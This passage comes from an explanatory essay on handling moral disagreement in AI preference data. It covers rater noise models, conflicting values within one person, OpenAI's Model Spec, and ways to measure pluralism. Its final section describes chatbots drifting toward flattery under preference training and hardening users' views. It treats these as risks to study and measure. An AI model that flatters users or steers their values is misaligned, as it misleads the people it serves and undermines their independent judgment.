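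A developer with a model of each person still has to decide how to combine them if everyone will get the same answer. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine users, with about 14 choices per user. They combined these into one summary model with a single average score for each option and random variation around it. They proved that, in such a model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under all common voting rules, including Borda count. The choice of voting rule matters little here only because the summary model no longer contains opposed camps. In the Borda example, where the camps remain, A wins under majority rule and B under Borda count.

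### Explicit noise terms

Some models use the same scores for all raters but allow some raters to apply them more accurately than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes this approach. A simple version multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number specific to each rater. If A scores 0.41 higher than B, a careful rater with a multiplier of 3 would choose A 77% of the time, while a careless rater with a multiplier of 0 would choose at random.

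This is a good model of raters who have the same standards but vary in attention. It handles dissent poorly because someone who consistently chooses answers that the majority rejects will appear very inaccurate, and the model will give her choices little weight.

What looks like noise can also be a gap in the model's description of the cases. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, point out that

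average squared error on the data = average squared error on the true pattern + noise variance

A large prediction error does not show whether a preference model has missed a shared pattern or people's judgments simply vary. In one study of 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between groups of pedestrians, researchers trained a neural network with no psychological theory and used its predictions to estimate the true pattern. With enough data, the network predicted choices better than a simple model that added up values for each victim, so the simple model was missing something systematic. Adding principles that apply when the two groups differ in characteristics such as age or sex closed much of the gap. These principles captured reactions that many people shared, so a developer would have been wrong to treat them as noise or individual opinion.

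The models can be compared by what they assume about the disagreement left unexplained:

| Model | Assumed source of unexplained disagreement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One shared score | Random errors about scores that everyone shares | Settled minorities look like mistakes |
| Distribution of scores | Anything that makes an answer's score vary | Stable opinion and noise look the same |
| Hidden groups | A few types of people, plus noise within each type | Different groupings can fit the same choices |
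| Hierarchical | Individual differences around a group average, plus noise | People with few ratings look too conventional |
| Personal noise levels | Some raters make more errors than others | Dissenters look careless |

### Conflicting values within one person

All these models assume that each person has a definite preference between two answers, A and B, even if she reports it inconsistently. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They describe a person as having several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting her family. For each choice, they add up the strength of the priorities that favour A and, separately, the strength of those that favour B.

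If a person's totals for two options are both low, she is indifferent, as she might be about whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are high and similar, she is in conflict, as she might be if the trolley will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, so it predicts a roughly 50–50 choice in both cases and cannot distinguish indifference from conflict.

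Interviews about kidney allocation suggest that such conflict is common. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in 20 transcripts, such as hesitation or discomfort with choosing, and 18 contained at least one. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Some of the instability in repeated kidney choices could therefore come from people whose stable values conflict.

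Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much forced choices distort what a model learns. Their simulated people had five priorities and resolved indecision by tossing a coin, following their top priority, or favouring the candidate most like themselves. A standard model misjudged the weights of the priorities by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, its decisions lost at most 2.6% of the available benefit, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39%. Developers may be able to ignore this distortion if they only want good typical decisions, but not if they want to tell people what their values are or have to handle rare and difficult cases.

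The model learned much faster when the simulated people could say they were undecided. In one condition, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions and 0.34 when the model discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the competing priorities are nearly balanced or barely relevant. Having the simulated people distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no difference. But they reported their indecision honestly, while real raters might choose "can't decide" to save effort.

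Pairwise choices do not reveal some priorities. Suppose a person must decide whether a relative or a stranger should receive each of two identical goods, and she cares mostly about equality, so she wants each of them to get one. If someone asks her about each good separately, equality gives her no reason to favour either person, because the right answer depends on who gets the other good. She therefore picks her relative both times, because of a weaker preference for family, and the model learns to give the relative everything. If equality has a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1, an even split is worth 0.95 to her and the learned rule only 0.10. Flanigan and Si prove that, for priorities like this, even unlimited pairwise choices would not reveal the weight.

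### Data that would separate the parts

Each part of the residual requires a different kind of evidence:

| Part of the unexplained disagreement | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Noise | The same people judge the same items again |
| General strictness | Many ratings per person, on items that other people also rate |
| Person-by-case interaction | Shared items that the same people judge more than once |
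| Hidden groups | Many ratings per person on shared items, or rankings of three or more answers |
| Indecision | An option to say that the answers are equal or too hard to compare |
| Concerns about a whole pattern of decisions | People's reasons, and choices between complete policies |

Flanigan and Si suggest collecting people's reasons by first asking them to describe their priorities, then asking them to explain their choices and adding any new priorities that come up. These explanations are hard to translate into numbers, but people can read and correct a list of priorities, as they can a value profile.

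A developer does not need to collect all of this for every item. Suppose 1,000 raters each make 50 judgments comparing pairs of answers. Each rater could judge 30 new pairs and 15 pairs from a shared pool of 50, then judge 5 of those 15 again. Each shared pair would then have about 300 raters, 100 of whom had judged it twice. The rate at which raters' first and second judgments match would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points for a single pair and roughly 1 point for the whole pool. The repeats would take up only a tenth of the ratings and would let the developer find out how much of the disagreement is noise.

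## When an AI system should vary its answer

A developer who has separated settled opinion from noise still has to decide how a chatbot should use that opinion, and variance figures can't settle that. In Pew's survey, differences between countries account for 33% of the variance in whether people call homosexuality morally unacceptable, so knowing someone's country helps a model predict their answer. It doesn't follow that a chatbot should tell a gay man in Nigeria that he is doing wrong and a gay man in Sweden that he isn't. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a chatbot ought to repeat the majority view in its user's country, which no survey can establish.

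The choice also affects less divisive questions. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has dementia and needs more help than she can give, and asks whether she should put him in a care home. The chatbot could reflect what the public thinks, work from her own values, set out the range of reasonable views, or keep to some commitments regardless of what she or the public thinks.

### Arguments for and against each policy

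The argument for following public opinion is that a few companies now answer moral questions for an enormous number of people who never chose them for that role, and letting the public decide gives everyone an equal say. But majorities can be wrong, and many have approved of slavery. A chatbot that matched the public's distribution of views would also give strange advice. If 70% of people think it is acceptable to move a parent into a care home, the chatbot would tell 30% of users that it is wrong, whatever their circumstances.

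A defender can reply that the chatbot should report the percentages instead of drawing an answer at random, and that public opinion has more authority where people need one shared rule. A care home needs such a rule if its robot has to choose which resident to help first, but the woman's decision doesn't require one.

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether language models reflect national preferences in such decisions. They adapted Moral Machine dilemmas to robots, such as whether a robot should give therapy to three residents with dementia or to one. Four models, now fairly old, made 57,600 choices in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, with each language paired with a country. The models tracked national preferences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Prompts with contrasting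 examples from different cultures improved the results most consistently, while prompts that only told the models to reason sometimes worsened them.

Even perfect tracking of national preferences would be a weak basis for a robot's priorities. On the scale that Ng and Kasneci used, the preference for saving more people is 0.68 in the United States and 0 in Japan. Japanese users still preferred to save more people, because 0 only marks the weakest preference among 117 countries. The original choices were forced, so they may also exaggerate how much people want to rank anyone by age or status. Ng and Kasneci describe the national figures as statistical tendencies, not prescriptions.

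For a personal decision, there is a stronger case for using the user's own values. The woman has to live with the result, and she knows her father. But her father has to live with it too, and a chatbot that served any user's values would help a selfish son neglect his father. The chatbot can work from a user's values without accepting his conclusion, by pointing out where it conflicts with other things he cares about. This works if he has reasoned badly but not if he really is selfish, so the chatbot also needs to give the father's interests some weight regardless of the user's values.

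A chatbot that sets out the reasonable views doesn't have to guess what the user values, and she may be persuaded by a view she hadn't considered. Critics can object that somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. Every policy requires the developer to make some such decision, though, and here the developer can at least check the list against views that people hold and can defend. Critics can also object that a list of views is unhelpful, which is a more serious problem for someone who is exhausted and has to decide by Friday. But the chatbot can set out the considerations and then help her apply them.

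Finally, some answers arguably shouldn't depend on the audience. If slavery is wrong, it is wrong even where most people approve of it. But it is difficult to decide what else belongs on a list of fixed answers. Adding the moral acceptability of homosexuality would contradict 96% of Nigerian adults in Pew's survey, but leaving it off might allow a chatbot to condemn its gay users. The people who write the list work for a handful of companies, and earlier generations were certain of things that we now reject. Yet leaving the list empty would also be a moral choice by the same people, and a short public list at least lets outsiders argue about what is on it.

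### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

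On contested moral questions, OpenAI's policy is closest to presenting the range of views. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to answer a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Models were to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. OpenAI made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, telling models to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong when asked whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified.

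Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version keeps objectivity as the default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before this version, explains that a model may adapt its tone to hints but should change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction, so that the user can see that the answer has shifted.

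The new version also has a section on memory and context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that a model should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. The table combines these rules with those in the 2025 version, whose wording OpenAI may since have changed.

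| Information | What it can change | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The facts in the answer, and the recommendation where the law draws a distinction, such as an age limit | 2025 |
| Social norms | The context in the answer (2025), and how the model itself behaves (2026) | Both |
| Explicit request for a perspective | The viewpoint of the answer, within OpenAI's safety limits | 2026 |
| Inferred preferences | Style and relevant details, but never against an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority | 2026 |
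| Demographic traits | Not which option the model favours, unless law or context requires it | 2025 |

A model that follows local norms when it drafts a letter of condolence is being considerate, but the rule on social norms doesn't commit it to endorsing the local majority's view of divorce. A user's stated identity also doesn't amount to an explicit request, since a woman who mentions that she is Catholic hasn't asked for a Catholic answer.

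OpenAI was stricter about politics in the 2025 version. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may offer information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

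OpenAI also collects public input on the Spec through feedback forms, public criticism and a programme called collective alignment. The public can influence the rules, but a broad group of OpenAI staff must approve final changes. OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for restraint, but the company still makes some moral judgments, such as deciding that euthanasia is open to debate and slavery is not.

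The Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the "constitution" for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as a set of written principles that guides the model's behaviour and makes the values behind it more transparent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the contrast may have widened. An explicit rule can forbid a model to change its verdict because of an inferred identity, and outsiders can test whether the model complies. A developer who relies more on character leaves more of that decision to the model's judgment in each case. The model may then answer better in situations that nobody foresaw, but its answers are harder to predict from the published document.

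AI systems also do not always follow their developers' published policies. OpenAI reported overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models on tests of an earlier Spec, and it acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

### Three answers to the care-home question

Suppose the woman writes in Korean. The chatbot infers that she is Korean, assumes that she thinks children should look after their parents at home, and advises her to care for her father there. But she may have grown up in Canada. Even if she grew up in Korea, she may disagree with most Koreans, because demographic facts only weakly predict an individual's judgments. If she shares the majority view, she already knows what it is and is asking whether it should decide her father's case.

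Where her father lives matters more than her nationality, because it determines which homes are available, what they cost, what public support he can get and who may legally decide for him. The chatbot can ask where he lives. Local custom is also relevant because it affects the consequences of her decision. If she expects her relatives to condemn her, she may want help explaining the decision to them.

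Suppose she has told the chatbot that she once promised never to put her father in a home, and that keeping promises is very important to her. The chatbot would do better to ask what the promise was for than to tell her to keep him at home. If her father feared that his family would abandon him, moving him to a good home nearby and visiting daily might honour the promise better than leaving him alone while she works. If he meant that he wanted to stay in his own house, she might pay for help there. The same value can support either decision, depending on facts she hasn't told the chatbot.

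The source of the information also matters. If she had only mentioned promises months earlier, while complaining about a late delivery, the chatbot would have no good reason to base its advice on them. KIberblick reports that models should weigh the benefit of using such context against the risk that it is outdated or misunderstood. They should also answer fully and accurately when a user asks how they used it. If she asked, it would be hard to defend an answer that the chatbot had based on her inferred nationality without telling her.

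An answer that sets out the considerations would cover her father's safety at home, his wishes and whether he can still express them, the quality of the available care homes, her health and work, and what her siblings could do. It takes account of her father's interests without needing any information about her values. Its weakness is that a leaflet could give her much the same information.

The most useful reply would probably start with these considerations, ask a few questions, and then tell her what her answers imply. The chatbot might say that if his safety at night matters most to her and nobody can stay with him, the home looks like the better choice. She can see which of her priorities this recommendation depends on and reject it if the chatbot has them wrong.

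OpenAI's 2025 example of similar advice is more reserved. A user asks whether to break up with a partner. In the approved reply, the model says only the user can decide and asks when things began to change. In the unacceptable reply, it says that merely asking the question shows the relationship is over. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec because their answers are too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases, and the older break-up example has the same weakness. It gives little guidance on how to advise a daughter whose father wanders onto a busy road at night, since telling her that only she can decide would be poor advice.

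### Evidence for a claim of pluralism

A developer who claims that a chatbot handles such questions pluralistically needs different evidence for each version of the claim. For a claim to present the range of views, Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

coverage = supported views that the model presents / all supported views

validity = supported views that the model presents / all views that the model presents

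Suppose interviews with families identify four positions on care homes that people hold and can defend. A model that presents five positions, including three of those four, has a coverage of 75% and a validity of 60%. It could raise its coverage by listing everything it can generate, but validity would probably fall. Researchers must also count paraphrases of the same view only once. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria and tested coverage of the views held in a particular country or subgroup. A claim that a chatbot presents the range of reasonable Indian opinion would therefore need new research.

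For a claim that a model can answer from a group's perspective, showing that its answers change is not enough. They have to move closer to those of real people in the group:

improvement = distance of default answers from the group's − distance of steered answers from the group's

Suppose 60% of a group accept care homes, and a model accepts them in 50% of its answers by default. When a developer tells it to answer as a member of the group, the figure rises to 90%. The model has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 0.1 to 0.3, an improvement of −0.2, so it now represents the group less accurately. If the developer steers the model by a value instead of a group, the evidence that the steering works has to concern that value. For example, people who hold the value could judge whether the answer follows from it.

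A developer who claims that a model matches a population needs to compare the whole distribution of answers, and to report separate results for any subgroups the model is claimed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani measure the mismatch with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. In their example, a model swaps the answers of two equally large groups (80% and 20%), so the distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

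The distance can also be small when a model misses a minority view. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model predicts that nobody holds a view that one person in ten holds. The result may also depend on how the model is questioned, because its sampled answers can differ from the percentages it states when asked directly.

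All these tests compare a model with what people think, so a model could pass them and still give bad advice.

### Flattery and hardened views

A chatbot that adapts to people's values may end up telling them what they want to hear. The training method described in the previous section could cause this even if people only slightly prefer agreement. Suppose that 60% of the time, users choose an answer that agrees with them over an equally good one that challenges them. With the same settings as in the earlier example, a chatbot that agreed with users half the time before training would agree with them 98% of the time afterward.

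Using an AI judge, Zhang and colleagues showed that training can move a model towards the values of whoever rates its answers, if those answers are varied enough. A chatbot trained on one user's ratings would presumably move towards her values too. If she kept using it, that wouldn't show that she approved of the change, since Wu and Bodhwani point out that engagement is not necessarily endorsement.

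Adaptation could also make accidental opinions permanent. In the retest study of sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale within about a week. If a chatbot stored a user's first answer as one of her values, that answer would be the opposite of the one she would give a week later in about one case in seven. If the chatbot kept reminding her of her first answer, she might adopt it to stay consistent.

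OpenAI's rule against turning one-off requests into lasting preferences should reduce this risk. The company also wants models to help users reflect. For example, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, a model can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI also warns in that passage against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model should not treat its prediction of what a user would conclude on reflection as a decision she has already made. With the woman from the earlier example, the model would raise the possibility that her father's needs have changed since she made the promise, and leave her to decide whether that releases her.

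Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal whether a chatbot had hardened people's views. If it predicts a user's moral judgments better after six months, it may have learned her views or shifted them toward what it kept telling her. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some users to a chatbot that adapts to their values and others to one that presents the same considerations to everyone. They could then measure both groups' views outside the chatbot and check whether people in the first group had become more extreme or less able to explain opposing views.
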